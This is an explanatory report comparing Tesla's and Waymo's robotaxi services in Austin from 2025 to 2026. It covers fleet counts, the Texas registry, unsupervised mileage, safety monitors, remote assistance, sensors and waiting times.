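# Tesla's robotaxi fleet in Austin compared with Waymo's, 2025 to 2026

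## The two robotaxi services in Austin and the comparison made in December 2025

Two companies run robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, for paying passengers in Austin, Texas: Waymo, a division of Google's parent company Alphabet, and the electric carmaker Tesla, which calls its service Robotaxi. Ewing (2025) reported in the New York Times article *Tesla Robotaxis lagging on US roads* that in late December 2025 Tesla had about 30 robotaxis in the city and Waymo about 200. A Tesla employee rode in every Robotaxi that carried passengers, while Waymo's passengers rode without any staff in the car. Tesla's share price had nevertheless hit a record that month, in part because many investors expected the company to dominate a driverless taxi market worth trillions of dollars. Critics thought the difference between the two fleets showed how far those investors' expectations exceeded the facts. Tesla's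 supporters argued that the gap was deliberate and temporary.

### Two launches

Waymo had a long head start. It began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009 and opened its first commercial taxi service in Phoenix in 2018. It came to Austin on March 4, 2025, in partnership with Uber, and passengers there can get a Waymo only through Uber's app. At the launch, Uber (2025) said that someone who orders an ordinary Uber may be offered a Waymo at no extra cost, and can accept it or switch to a car with a driver. Riders who accept use their phone to unlock the car, an electric Jaguar I-PACE, and start the trip. They can raise their chances of being matched with a Waymo in the app's settings. The service covered 37 square miles at first, from Hyde Park through downtown to Montopolis.

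Tesla followed with its own service on June 22, 2025. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had promised in 2019 that driverless Teslas would be on the road the next year, and had repeated the promise several times since (Condon, 2025, *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee*). Tesla started with only 10 to 20 Model Ys, the sport utility vehicle it already sells to the public, according to Bloomberg News' *Tesla’s Modest Robotaxi Rollout Staged for Retail Investors* (2025). Condon put the number at 10 or 12. Tesla picked the first riders, mostly small investors and social media personalities friendly to the company, who streamed their trips live and paid a flat $4.20 each.

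The cars ran from 6 a.m. to midnight inside a geofence, a software boundary the cars will not cross, and the airport was outside it. Tesla also planned to avoid bad weather and difficult intersections and to turn away anyone under 18, according to Reuters' *Driverless dreams* (2025). Most of the videos from the first day were uneventful, but Bloomberg News reported that when one streamer pressed the button meant to make the car pull over, the car stopped briefly in the middle of the road.

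The services differed in access as well as size. Any Uber customer inside Waymo's area could get a Waymo from the first day, whereas Tesla's first riders needed an invitation. Tesla widened its service over the summer but did not publish how many cars it had, which matters a good deal for the December comparison.

### Who is responsible for the driving

Regulators sort automated cars into levels by how much of the driving a human still has to do. For taxis, the important difference is between Level 3 and Level 4. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes a Level 3 car as one that handles the driving but may hand it back, so a driver must stay available. A Level 4 car is fully responsible for the driving within limited service areas and needs no human driver there. NHTSA summarizes Level 4 for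 the public as "System Drives, You Ride". A Level 5 car can drive itself on all roads and in all conditions.

A geofence is therefore no mark against either company, since a limited area is part of the definition of Level 4. It is harder to say where the Teslas of 2025 belonged. The driver's seat was empty, which looks like Level 4. But the definition turns on whether the car needs a human, and Tesla kept an employee in each car in case it did. (The Full Self-Driving software that Tesla sells to ordinary owners sits lower on the scale, because the owner must watch the road and be ready to take control at any moment. Musk said that the Robotaxis would run on an improved version of it.)

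That employee is a safety monitor, who rides in the car and can stop it or take over. At the launch the monitors sat in the front passenger seat, and Fortune (2025) reported that it was unclear how much influence they had over the car. About three weeks later, a rider, Joe Tegtmeyer, posted that his Robotaxi had failed to notice an approaching train at a railroad crossing, and that the monitor had to hold the car until the train had passed. Tegtmeyer was not a critic of the service, and Fortune (2025) reported that he went on to argue that Tesla should add cars because waits had grown to 20 minutes. His account doesn't show how often the cars made errors, but it does show that at least one monitor had to intervene.

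Waymo's cars have no monitor on board, but when a car's software cannot determine what to do, it can request remote assistance from staff who advise or direct the car. Tesla also watches its cars remotely, in addition to having a person in the seat. For a long time the public knew little about this work. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Waymo, Tesla and five other companies to ask about it. In the resulting report, his office argues that such reliance on remote workers raises questions about how autonomous the cars are.

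Waymo replied that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any moment for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is roughly one agent for every 43 cars. The agents work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* adds that only a separate team in the United States, which handles crashes and other safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle.

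The ratio suggests that a Waymo drives itself most of the time, since one person could hardly steer 43 cars. It doesn't measure how often the cars request help, and none of the seven companies disclosed that to Markey. Because it is an average, it also doesn't show how much help the cars need on a bad day. On the weekend before Christmas 2025, Waymo shut down its San Francisco service after its cars had trouble at traffic lights that had gone dark. Gizmodo's *Comparisons Between Waymo and Tesla Miss How Strange the Robotaxi Race Is* reports that the cars sent so many requests for human feedback at once that a backlog built up. An employee in each car might have cleared the backlog sooner.

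In December 2025, both companies paid people to back up the software. Tesla needed at least one person for each car carrying passengers, while one person at Waymo could support dozens of cars. Waymo calls miles driven without an employee aboard "rider-only", and Tesla calls such trips "unsupervised".

### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

The cars also use different sensors. A Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar. Lidar measures distance by sending out a pulse of laser light and timing the echo. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled about 60 metres, to an object 30 metres away and back. Radar works in much the same way with radio waves, which give a coarser picture but pass through fog and rain more easily. Cameras capture colours, signs and traffic lights, which radar and lidar detect poorly or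 not at all, but the software has to work out distance from the images.

For nearly two decades, most engineers in the field held that a safe self-driving car needed all three, because each could make up for the weaknesses of the others. According to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Tesla broke with that view in 2016 and bet that cameras and sufficient computing power would be enough. Its Robotaxis carry no lidar. Musk defends the bet largely on cost and speed. Cameras cost much less than the extra sensors, and he told investors that relying on them lets Tesla put taxis on the road faster. He has also said that cameras alone will be safe.

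Because Tesla relies on cameras alone, its cars have no second kind of sensor to check what the cameras miss in glare or darkness. Good enough software might make up for this, but the handful of supervised cars in Austin did not provide enough evidence to tell in 2025. People therefore expected different things from the same small fleet. Those who thought cameras were enough saw a cheap car that Tesla already built in large numbers and that needed only finished software, while those who doubted it saw a car that might never be able to operate without its monitor.

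### Thirty against two hundred

The New York Times published Ewing's report from Austin on December 25, 2025, under the headline "Tesla Robotaxis Are Big on Wall St. but Lagging on Roads", and the Bangkok Post reprinted it two days later. Besides the two fleet counts, Ewing gave Waymo's total as more than 2,500 vehicles across Austin and four other cities. He quoted Kara Kockelman, who studies transportation at the University of Texas at Austin. She had never seen a Robotaxi there but said Waymos were "around all the time". Ewing also noted that at least one Tesla had driven that month with nobody in it. Those drives were tests, and no Robotaxi passenger in Austin had yet ridden without a monitor.

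The figures date from December 2025, even if a later retelling carries a different date. Ewing wrote that Tesla's shares had hit their record "this month", and Gizmodo gives the record as a close of $489.88 in early or mid-December. The comparison also describes every Tesla with passengers as having an employee aboard. That stopped being true on January 22, 2026, when Tesla began to carry passengers in "a few" Austin cars without safety monitors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026).

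Waymo supplied the figure of 200 for its fleet, roughly the number ArenaEV had printed the month before. For Tesla, Ewing relied on a website that tallies sightings. Gizmodo identified the site as the work of Ethan McKanna, a robotaxi enthusiast in Austin whose project, Robotaxi Tracker, has since become a standard source on both fleets. Outsiders had been estimating the size of Tesla's fleet for months. In *Google’s Waymo now has 2,000 autonomous cars in service*, Molla estimated 30 cars in the summer of 2025 by taking the top of the launch estimate, 20, and adding the 50% increase that Tesla had announced. Molla called that estimate generous, but if it was right, the fleet had barely grown by Christmas.

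McKanna, an engineering student, worked out how Tesla's Robotaxi app communicates and used this to track the service's availability. Two days before the Times report, Benzinga's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Project Is Smaller Than Elon Musk's Claims* (2025) reported that the tracker showed 32 Model Ys, an average wait of 14 minutes, and a service that was unavailable about 60% of the time. McKanna thought that perhaps one to five cars were out at a time. That estimate is uncertain because it was based on a conversation with somebody who had filmed and researched the Tesla depot, but it would explain why a transportation professor living in Austin never saw one in the six months after the launch.

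The same tracker had found only 63 Waymos in Austin. Comparing 32 Teslas with 63 Waymos gives Waymo a lead of about two to one, while comparing 30 with 200 gives nearly seven to one. The second ratio is probably more accurate, because a tally of sightings misses more cars in a big fleet than in a small one that fans are hunting for. But the tally also includes every car spotted since the service began, so the 30 Teslas had each appeared at some point since June, and far fewer may have been working on a given afternoon. Waymo's figure may also overstate the number in use, since a company that says it has 200 vehicles on the road need not have all of them carrying passengers at once. A strict count of either active fleet would include only cars that observers had seen carrying passengers over some recent period, and neither number was limited in that way.

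A count of cars also treats a Tesla with a monitor as equivalent to a Waymo without one. Jeff Dean, chief scientist at Google DeepMind, which like Waymo is part of Alphabet, preferred to compare miles. He wrote in December 2025 that Waymo had reached 96 million rider-only miles and that Tesla had nowhere near as many. Tesla had no rider-only miles with paying passengers in Austin. Musk replied to Dean that Waymo "never really had a chance against Tesla".

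Gizmodo accepted that Tesla was well behind but argued that the comparison overlooked investors' main hopes. These rested less on the Model Ys in Austin than on the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals that Musk had unveiled in 2024, and on the idea that private owners would send their Cybercabs out to earn fares. The Cybercab had yet to carry a paying passenger in December 2025. It entered paid service in Austin in September 2026.

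In November 2026 Tesla passed Waymo in Texas's statewide register of cars authorized to run driverless, so the December 2025 comparison of 30 Tesla robotaxis with 200 Waymo robotaxis no longer describes the two fleets. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo still drove about seven times as many miles as Tesla nationwide in October 2026, although Tesla had driven more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week.

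## How many cars, miles and rides: June 2025 to December 2026

Texas keeps a public list of the cars that companies may run there commercially without a driver. Between late May and December 4, 2026, Tesla's part of that list grew from 42 cars to 1,958. Waymo's grew from 577 to 1,321 by mid-November. These are the most reliable fleet counts available, but they cover the whole state and include cars that have not yet carried a passenger. The best evidence of how many cars are in service comes from volunteers who photograph license plates, and the best evidence of miles driven comes from the companies' own reports. Much of the argument in 2026 over who was ahead came from people comparing different kinds of numbers.

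### Counting by sight

Before the state list opened, outsiders could count Tesla's cars only by looking for them. Robotaxi Tracker still works this way, following the steps in its *Methodology*. A volunteer who spots a robotaxi sends in its license plate and at least one photo. An administrator checks both, looks for duplicates, and adds the car with the date it was first seen. Later sightings, and trips that riders log with a screenshot, update the date it was last seen.

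One database can therefore give several fleet sizes for the same day. The largest includes every car anyone has ever found, a smaller one leaves out test vehicles, and the smallest includes only cars active during a period such as the past week.

A count of robotaxis found by volunteers tends to rise as they find more, even if Tesla adds none. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Appears to Have 29 Robotaxis in Operation in Austin* (2025) took its figure on December 1 from a crowdsourced tally of license plates. Three weeks later, Electrek (2025) reported that McKanna's tracker had found 32. By about February 2026 the number was 42, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet reaches new milestone that should expel common complaint*. Some of the 13 cars added to the count since December 1 may have been operating in Austin since the summer. The milestone in Teslarati's title was a fleet of 200, including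 158 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, where an employee sits in the driver's seat. Waymo had 200 cars in Austin alone two months earlier.

In May 2026, two articles used the same tracker to reach opposite conclusions about whether Tesla's unsupervised fleet was growing. CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing* (2026) reported on May 13 that volunteers had found 39 unsupervised Teslas, 27 of them in Austin, including several new ones in the past month. Austin also had 56 cars marked inactive and 38 Cybercabs in a test fleet. About two weeks later, Carscoops reported that the fleet was shrinking, because only 20 unsupervised Teslas had been in use during the previous seven days: 14 in Austin, three in Dallas and three in Houston. Both reports can be right, because the first counted every car volunteers had found so far and the second counted only those seen in use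 that week.

On June 3, Electrek (2026) reported 20 active unsupervised cars in Austin alone. Carscoops had given 20 as the total for all cities, with 14 in Austin. Its city counts add up to that total, so 14 is more likely to be the Austin figure.

An active count also depends on how hard people look for the cars. Carscoops, citing Electrek, put the whole Tesla fleet, with and without employees aboard, at 34 active cars that week, down from 107 in April. Yet in the same week, Dnistran (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Promised 1,000 Texas Robotaxis Last Year. It’s Nowhere Near That* that roughly 580 Teslas were offering rides in San Francisco, all with a driver at the wheel. It is unlikely that nearly all of those cars stayed parked. A Model Y with a person at the wheel looks like any other Model Y, and volunteers may have lost interest in photographing them. The steep fall between April and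 May probably reflects both a real decline and fewer sightings, and the tracker's data can't separate the two.

The volunteers have found far fewer of Waymo's cars, and Robotaxi Tracker says its list of them is incomplete. It bases Waymo's growth chart on company statements and reports in major news outlets. The Tesla chart counts license plates found on the street, so the two charts are not directly comparable.

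### Estimating cars from waiting times

Robotaxi Tracker also uses waiting times in Tesla's app to estimate how many Teslas are operating, because sightings arrive late. Its software requests a waiting time at fixed points across the service area and converts each one into a radius, the distance a car could cover in that time. For the upper limit, it places imaginary cars at the sampled points and finds the smallest number whose circles cover every point. For the lower limit, it finds the largest group of points so far apart that no single car could serve any two of them. The published estimate is the geometric mean of the two limits, which is the square root of their product. With limits of four and nine cars, the estimate is √(4 × 9), or six.

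The method is less reliable on busy days because the software drops any point where the app shows "high demand" instead of a wait in minutes. An afternoon when every car has a passenger can therefore look like one with hardly any cars. The estimate is also less accurate if Tesla's app quotes longer waits than riders actually face.

McKanna's guess, in December 2025, that only one to five cars were out at a time can be checked against Tesla's mileage. Robotaxi Tracker bases its Austin curve on the cumulative paid miles Tesla has confirmed: 7,000 by July 23, 2025, 250,000 by October 22, and 650,000 by January 28, 2026. Over the 98 days between the last two dates, the fleet averaged about 4,100 miles a day. Thirty cars could cover that by driving 136 miles each, which is ordinary for a taxi. Five cars would each have had to drive more than 800 miles a day, or 34 miles an hour around the clock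 without stopping to charge or pick up riders. So if the totals are all Austin miles, Tesla must have had more than five cars out on a typical day that winter, though McKanna's guess may be right for a slow hour.

### The Texas registry

On May 28, 2026, Texas began requiring state authorization for companies that carry people or goods in automated vehicles without a human driver. According to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles page *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, a company applies once and, after approval, adds and deletes its own vehicles on the state's list. The public can check whether a company is authorized on a lookup page, which the department announced in *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

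The first official count of Tesla's driverless cars in Texas showed 42 registered at the end of May 2026, compared with 577 for Waymo, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2026). Gizmodo's *Waymo Is Fleetmogging Tesla in Texas* (2026) reported that the list also included 317 cars from Avride and 47 from Nuro, two smaller operators that work with Uber. Tesla therefore had fewer registered cars than Nuro.

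A company must acknowledge in writing that its listed cars have Texas titles and registration, insurance, a recording device and the ability to bring themselves to a safe state if the driving system fails. Texas also defines an automated vehicle as one capable of Level 4 or Level 5 automation. But the rules do not require the company to use the cars it lists. Authorization is free and does not expire, so a company can list cars well before it needs them. The registered fleet is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the number of driverless cars in commercial service in Texas.

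The registry also covers only driverless operation. The state's definition of commercial activity excludes any car with an employee at the wheel, however many passengers it carries. The 42 Teslas counted in May are therefore a different set of cars from the 30 supervised ones counted in December.

In May 2026, when the fleet was small, the state registry and the volunteers' count agreed closely. Dnistran noted that Robotaxi Tracker, whose volunteers had not seen the official list, showed 39 unsupervised Teslas in Texas against the state's 42. EVXL's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Filings Reveal Just 42 Texas Vehicles* (2026) added that perhaps 20 of the 42 were working, which matches Carscoops' count of cars seen in use that week.

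The state does not record which city a car works in. Dnistran used the tracker to estimate that about 30 of the 42 Teslas were in Austin, with the other 12 split evenly between Dallas and Houston. Waymo's 577 cars served Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. Its December 2025 figure of 200 was for Austin alone, so the increase from 200 to 577 does not measure growth in any one city.

### The counts in order

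| Date | Area | Tesla | Waymo | Type of count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Austin | about 30 | about 200 | Tesla: cars sighted since launch, with an employee aboard when carrying passengers. Waymo: company figure | Ewing |
| About February 2026 | Austin | 42 | – | Cars sighted | Teslarati |
| May 28, 2026 | Texas | 42 | 577 | Registered fleet | Insurance Journal |
| Late May 2026 | Texas | 20, of which 14 in Austin | – | Active fleet over seven days, unsupervised | Carscoops |
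| July 15, 2026 | Texas | 175 | 642 | Registered fleet | Basenor |
| September 3, 2026 | Texas | about 420 | – | Registered fleet | Texas registry |
| October 21, 2026 | Texas | 811 | – | Registered fleet | Texas registry |
| November 10, 2026 | Texas | 1,302 | 1,297 | Registered fleet | Texas registry |
| November 17, 2026 | Texas | 1,507 | 1,321 | Registered fleet | IT之家 |
| December 4, 2026 | Texas | 1,958 | – | Registered fleet | Texas registry |

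The July figures come from Basenor's *Tesla Registers 58 More Model Ys for Texas Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a vendor's blog post about a single day on which Tesla's total rose from 117 to 175. Most of the later growth came in larger batches. IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, describes one of them in detail. Tesla had first passed Waymo on November 10, by five cars, but Waymo retook the lead and was ahead by 15 at 3:45 p.m. on November 17. Tesla then registered 200 Cybercabs and one Model Y, which put it ahead by 186. When the two fleets are this close, the lead on a given day depends on which company filed last, and it can change without any change on the streets.

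On October 21, Tesla had 449 Cybercabs and 362 Model Ys, its ordinary sport utility vehicle, on the list. By November 10 it had 573 Cybercabs and about 730 Model Ys, so roughly three quarters of the cars it added in those three weeks were Model Ys. After that, almost every new car was a Cybercab. On December 4, Tesla led Waymo by 1,958 cars to 1,321. Tesla's cars were 1,224 Cybercabs and the same 734 Model Ys it had listed on November 17, while Waymo's were 874 Jaguar I-PACEs and 447 Ojais, its newer model.

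It is much less certain how many of the new Teslas carry passengers. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reported in late November that riders had logged only 518 of those 1,107 cars. Much of the gap is explained by how recently Tesla had registered many of them. It had 573 Cybercabs on the list before November 17, when it added at least 200, and it added another 285 on November 26, three days before the article. If most of the 518 came from the first 573, riders had found nearly all the cars registered before November 17. The 518 also includes every Cybercab anyone had ever seen, so it doesn't show how many were at work in a particular week.

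A mid-November video described by IT之家 also shows cars waiting, with more than 50 Cybercabs in a Dallas parking lot and more on a transporter nearby. Public Cybercab rides in Dallas began only on November 19. A car in that lot could have been on the state list for days or weeks without taking a fare, and the list would not show the difference.

EVXL predicted in May that Tesla would not have 1,000 active unsupervised robotaxis in Texas by the end of 2026, because that would require a fiftyfold increase in seven months. The registered fleet has grown almost 47-fold, but the prediction was about active cars, and neither the registry nor a cumulative list of sightings shows how many of those there are.

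### Miles without an employee aboard

Mileage avoids part of this problem, because a parked car adds nothing to it. In October 2026 Tesla began publishing a Robotaxi safety report, updated weekly, that gives the miles its cars have driven in each city with no safety monitor aboard. The first edition covered January 22, when unsupervised passenger service began, to October 18. It listed 608,130 miles for Dallas, second to Austin. Waymo publishes its rider-only miles by quarter in its Safety Impact data hub. Both companies count miles driven empty on the way to a customer as well as miles driven with a passenger. Both sets of figures come from the companies themselves.

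A Robotaxi Tracker chart comparing Tesla and Waymo in Austin led to a dispute in late October. It showed 438,000 unsupervised miles for Tesla in the week ending October 18, its best week so far, and 406,000 for Waymo in an average week from April to June. Jason Scharf, who posted the chart on X, suggested that the battle for the city might already be over, and Musk replied: "It was never a real contest." Lambert pointed to the caption, which identified Waymo's number as an average from the earlier period. Waymo releases its data about three months after a quarter ends, so its most recent figures in October were about four months old.

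Tesla's October figure was only 8% above Waymo's spring average, so Waymo would still have been ahead if its Austin driving had grown by more than 8% since then. Waymo's registered fleet in Texas more than doubled between mid-July and November 10, although some or all of the added cars may have gone to other cities. Tesla's figure had risen 30% in a week, from roughly 337,000 miles, which was well below Waymo's spring average. On this evidence, nobody outside Waymo could tell which company drove more in Austin that October.

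Such details do not change the national result. Waymo averaged 3.90 million rider-only miles a week in the second quarter, about seven times Tesla's best week of 558,000. Lambert adds that Waymo drove more miles in a week in each of Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles than Tesla did across its whole network. The mismatch of periods favors Tesla here, since any growth at Waymo after June would widen the gap. Austin accounted for nearly four fifths of Tesla's miles and about a tenth of Waymo's, so the Austin chart compared Tesla's main market with one of Waymo's smaller ones.

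Tesla's cumulative unsupervised mileage has grown quickly from a very low base. The company had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles by July 22, 2026, according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported the company's September 3 announcement that it had passed one million. By October 21 it had passed 3.3 million. Tesla therefore averaged about 15,000 miles a week in the first half-year, 100,000 a week in late summer and 335,000 a week in September and October.

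On December 2, Tesla said that its Robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. If all of those miles were unsupervised, the cars drove about 1.1 million miles a week between late October and the start of December, twice the best week on the October chart. That pace is plausible because the registered fleet in Texas more than doubled over the same period. But Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not say whether the total includes trips with an employee aboard or testing before paid service began. If it includes either, part of the increase since October comes from counting more kinds of miles, and the cars drove fewer than 1.1 million unsupervised miles a week.

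Even at 1.1 million miles a week, Tesla would have been driving less than a third as far as Waymo did in the second quarter of 2026. Waymo drove 50.7 million rider-only miles that quarter, or 10 million about every 18 days, bringing its total since 2020 to 271.3 million by the end of June. If Waymo keeps to its usual schedule, it will publish figures for July to September around the end of December 2026. Comparing the two companies over the same weeks of October will have to wait for the next release, in about March 2027.

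Charts of Tesla's daily mileage before the safety reports need more caution. Robotaxi Tracker had only Tesla's three official totals from July 2025 to January 2026, so it used a model to estimate the mileage for the days between them. The model treats a car as active from its first sighting until 30 days after its last. It smooths the daily number of active cars by adding a quarter of today's count to three quarters of yesterday's smoothed value, then divides the known miles among the days in proportion to the smoothed counts. The daily estimates therefore depend on when volunteers happened to see cars.

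### How many cars are in Austin now

The registry doesn't list cars by city, so there is no official count for Austin alone, but we can estimate one roughly from mileage. Waymo had about 3,500 cars nationwide in July 2026 and drove 3.90 million miles a week in the spring, or about 1,110 miles per car. At that rate, Waymo would need about 365 cars to drive its 406,000 weekly miles in Austin, up from 200 in December 2025. Tesla would need about 390 to drive its 438,000.

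Tesla probably had more than 390 cars in Austin in mid-October. Its unsupervised cars ran less than 24 hours a day at least until late August, and many had only just entered the fleet, so each may have driven less in a week. The total cannot have been much more than 800, because Tesla had 811 cars on the registry for all of Texas on October 21, and some of those worked in Dallas and Houston. This range is wide, but even its low end is far above the 30 Teslas in Austin a year earlier. Tesla's statewide fleet has more than doubled since October, but the registry doesn't show how many of the new cars stayed in Austin.

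### Rides per car

Benzinga's *Tesla Trailing Alphabet's Waymo on Robotaxis Without Safety Monitors, Says Gary Black* (2026) reports figures that Black, an investor at The Future Fund, shared in July 2026. He put Waymo at about 3,500 vehicles and 500,000 paid trips a week, and Tesla at an estimated 40 vehicles and 4,000 weekly rides. The Tesla figures are for cars without an employee aboard.

In July, each Tesla averaged 100 rides a week, or roughly 14 a day, and each Waymo averaged about 143, or roughly 20 a day. Waymo provided 125 times as many rides as Tesla, with 87.5 times as many cars and about 1.4 times as many rides per car. Nearly all of the difference came from the number of cars.

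Tesla's average is uncertain because its fleet is small and the number of cars is unclear. If 28 cars were in service instead of 40, each would have given 143 rides a week, the same as a Waymo. With the 175 cars that Tesla had registered in Texas by July 15, the average would fall to 23. Black's figure of 40 is close to the number registered in late May and well below the mid-July number, which suggests that he was counting cars in service or using an older number. An error of a few dozen cars would hardly change Waymo's average, because its fleet has 3,500 cars.

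In the October data, Tesla's best week was 558,000 miles, or 688 for each of the 811 cars on the Texas list. The true average per registered car was lower, because the total included miles driven in Florida, which the Texas list does not cover. Waymo's cars averaged about 1,110 miles a week. Tesla's lower average could mean that many of its cars were not yet in regular service, but shorter hours or fewer customers would have the same effect. Tesla has not published weekly counts of unsupervised rides, so Black's July estimate is still the only comparison of rides here.

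### Waiting times, service areas and hours

Passengers care about how long the nearest free car takes to arrive. If free cars are scattered at random over an area, the average straight-line distance to the nearest one is half the square root of the area per free car. By late 2026 Tesla's Austin service covered about 690 square miles. The nearest car would be 3.5 miles away on average with 14 free cars in that area, and about two thirds of a mile away with 400. Halving the distance takes four times as many free cars, and quadrupling the area doubles the distance. Waits lengthen when the service is busy because fewer cars are free.

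Tesla enlarged its service area much faster than its fleet in the first half of 2026. Until early June, unsupervised cars could operate only in a small part of South Austin, while cars with monitors went farther. On June 3 Tesla opened the whole Austin metropolitan area to unsupervised rides, when people were seeing about 14 such cars in the city each week. Electrek remarked that expanding the territory is the easy part when there are no vehicles to fill it. The expansion let more people request a ride but spread the few cars over a much larger area.

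Riders had complained about waiting times from the first weeks. The 20-minute waits in July 2025 and the 14-minute average that December date from when Tesla had a few dozen cars at most. Teslarati reported in about February 2026 that many riders still complained of excessive waits, though some had seen a marked improvement, especially in the Bay Area, where the fleet was larger. When Cybercab rides began in September, reviewers and passengers again complained of long waits, and also of drop-offs in the wrong place. Tesla then had only 45 Cybercabs on the Texas list.

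Robotaxi Tracker counts Tesla's service as available only when the app shows a wait time, and it averages only those waits. The average therefore leaves out people who could not get a car at all. The service was unavailable 60% of the time in December 2025, but that figure includes times when the app reported high demand, so it does not mean that Tesla had switched the service off for most of the day.

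Official hours were a poor guide to availability for the same reason. Tesla's Austin service closed from 2 a.m. to 6 a.m. until December 11, 2025, when it began running 24 hours a day, and the 60% finding came less than two weeks later. Cars without monitors also started with shorter hours, which Basenor's *Austin's Robotaxi Ramp-Up* (2026) gives as 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. in late August 2026. On November 12 Tesla moved all eight of its unsupervised markets, five in Texas and three in Florida, to 24-hour service.

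The Austin area is by far the largest of the eight. San Antonio has about 274 square miles, Houston 254, Dallas 150 and Fort Worth 144, while the three Florida areas together cover 109. In early December Tesla was also extending the Austin service north to the suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park, according to Kothari. Waymo's 37 square miles at its launch are not comparable to Tesla's area nearly two years later.

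Robotaxi Tracker collects waiting times for Tesla but not for Waymo, so there is no comparable data to show whether the larger Tesla fleet of late 2026 reaches passengers sooner than Waymo's does. A useful test would request both services from the same street corners at the same hours and record failed requests as well as waiting times.

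## The case that Tesla is far behind

In late 2025 Tesla's critics argued that the company ran so few robotaxis because it could not yet trust them without an employee aboard, while Waymo had begun running cars without one about five years earlier. They also pointed to Musk's long record of missed targets. Tesla's growth in autumn 2026 weakened this argument, since the company now carries passengers in eight markets with no employee in the car. But Waymo's fleet still drives many more miles, and Musk missed all the deadlines he had set for 2020 and 2025.

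In *Cash Cab Grab*, Landymore repeats two experts' judgments from the New York Times report. Raj Rajkumar, a pioneer of self-driving technology at Carnegie Mellon University, said that Tesla was "way behind Waymo". Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law who once worked for a self-driving start-up, was "deeply skeptical" that Tesla was close to building a real automated driving system. Adding more cars with monitors in them would not have answered Wansley's doubt about the system itself.

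### Why critics called the service a test

Just before the service opened in June 2025, Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon, wrote that from a safety point of view the launch comes when the company first takes the safety driver out of the car. A safety driver can catch the software's mistakes, and without one any mistake can cause a crash, whatever the company calls the trip. By this standard, the paid rides of 2025 were a test, and the real launch was the empty Teslas that people saw in Austin that December.

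Fred Lambert applied much the same standard to mileage, writing in Electrek's *Elon Musk delusionally claims Waymo ‘never had a chance’ against Tesla* that none of Tesla's Robotaxi miles counted as rider-only. Jeff Dean of Google DeepMind did credit Tesla with some driverless miles, recalling that it had reported 50,000 miles in April 2025 from cars driving themselves from the end of the factory line to a parking lot. CleanTechnica's *Tesla vs. Waymo Continued, & Elon Musk’s Big 2025 Robotaxi Rollout Miss* (2025) suggested that Dean might have been trolling.

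CleanTechnica's *The Tesla vs. Waymo Battle Rages on with New Comments* (2025) reprints the post that began the exchange, in which Dean attributed Waymo's progress to its "large volume of fully autonomous data". He had a serious reason for counting fully autonomous miles, because miles with a monitor are weaker evidence of the software's safety. If the monitor prevents a crash, someone who sees only the crash record can't tell that trip from one on which the software made no mistake.

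Even with no employee in the car, a Tesla robotaxi may still be supervised remotely. Koopman asked what Tesla's remote staff would do. If they respond when a car requests help, the arrangement resembles that of other American robotaxi companies. If they have to watch constantly and step in when the car misses a problem, the car is still supervised. Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026), a Bloomberg report from June, found that Tesla's staff in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area could operate the cars remotely as well as advise them, but did not establish how often they operated them.

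### Why removing the monitor is the hardest step

Robotaxi software has to handle even rare situations by itself unless there is a monitor aboard, in which case it only has to be good enough for one attentive person to cover for it. In *'Elon is gambling'*, Hetzner (2025) interviewed Elias Martinez, who runs a project in which Tesla owners log the failures of the Full Self-Driving software in their own cars. In July 2025, the project's data showed a critical disengagement, in which the driver has to take over to avoid danger, about once every 340 miles.

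The Robotaxis in Austin averaged about 4,100 miles a day the following winter. At Martinez's rate, their monitors would have had to step in about 12 times a day, which was manageable with an employee in each of 30 cars. A fleet of 500 cars, each driving as far, would have needed about 200 interventions a day. Martinez argued more generally that each added car raises the chance of a collision, so the software has to be nearly flawless before the fleet can grow.

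Most disengagements would not have ended in a crash. If one in 100 would have, the software alone would crash about every 34,000 miles. That is about 20 times as often as the average American driver, who goes 700,000 miles between crashes by the figure Tesla uses. The calculation is only illustrative, because volunteers collected the data in privately owned cars and the Robotaxis probably ran newer software. Martinez, however, thought the two versions performed about equally well, since both made mistakes such as driving in the wrong lane.

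Waymo similarly argues that its rivals shouldn't expect a quick breakthrough. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Thirumalai notes that even the largest AI models still make things up, and that a car on the road has no refresh button. Waymo benefits if people believe this, but it also has experience running a driverless service. It gave 14 million paid rides without an employee aboard in 2025 and 20 million over five years, according to KRDO, so about 70% of the five-year total came in 2025. Waymo needed a long time to get from its first driverless trips to a large service. Lambert put Tesla about five years behind even if it removed its monitors immediately, because it would still have to prove the cars safe and then add more of them.

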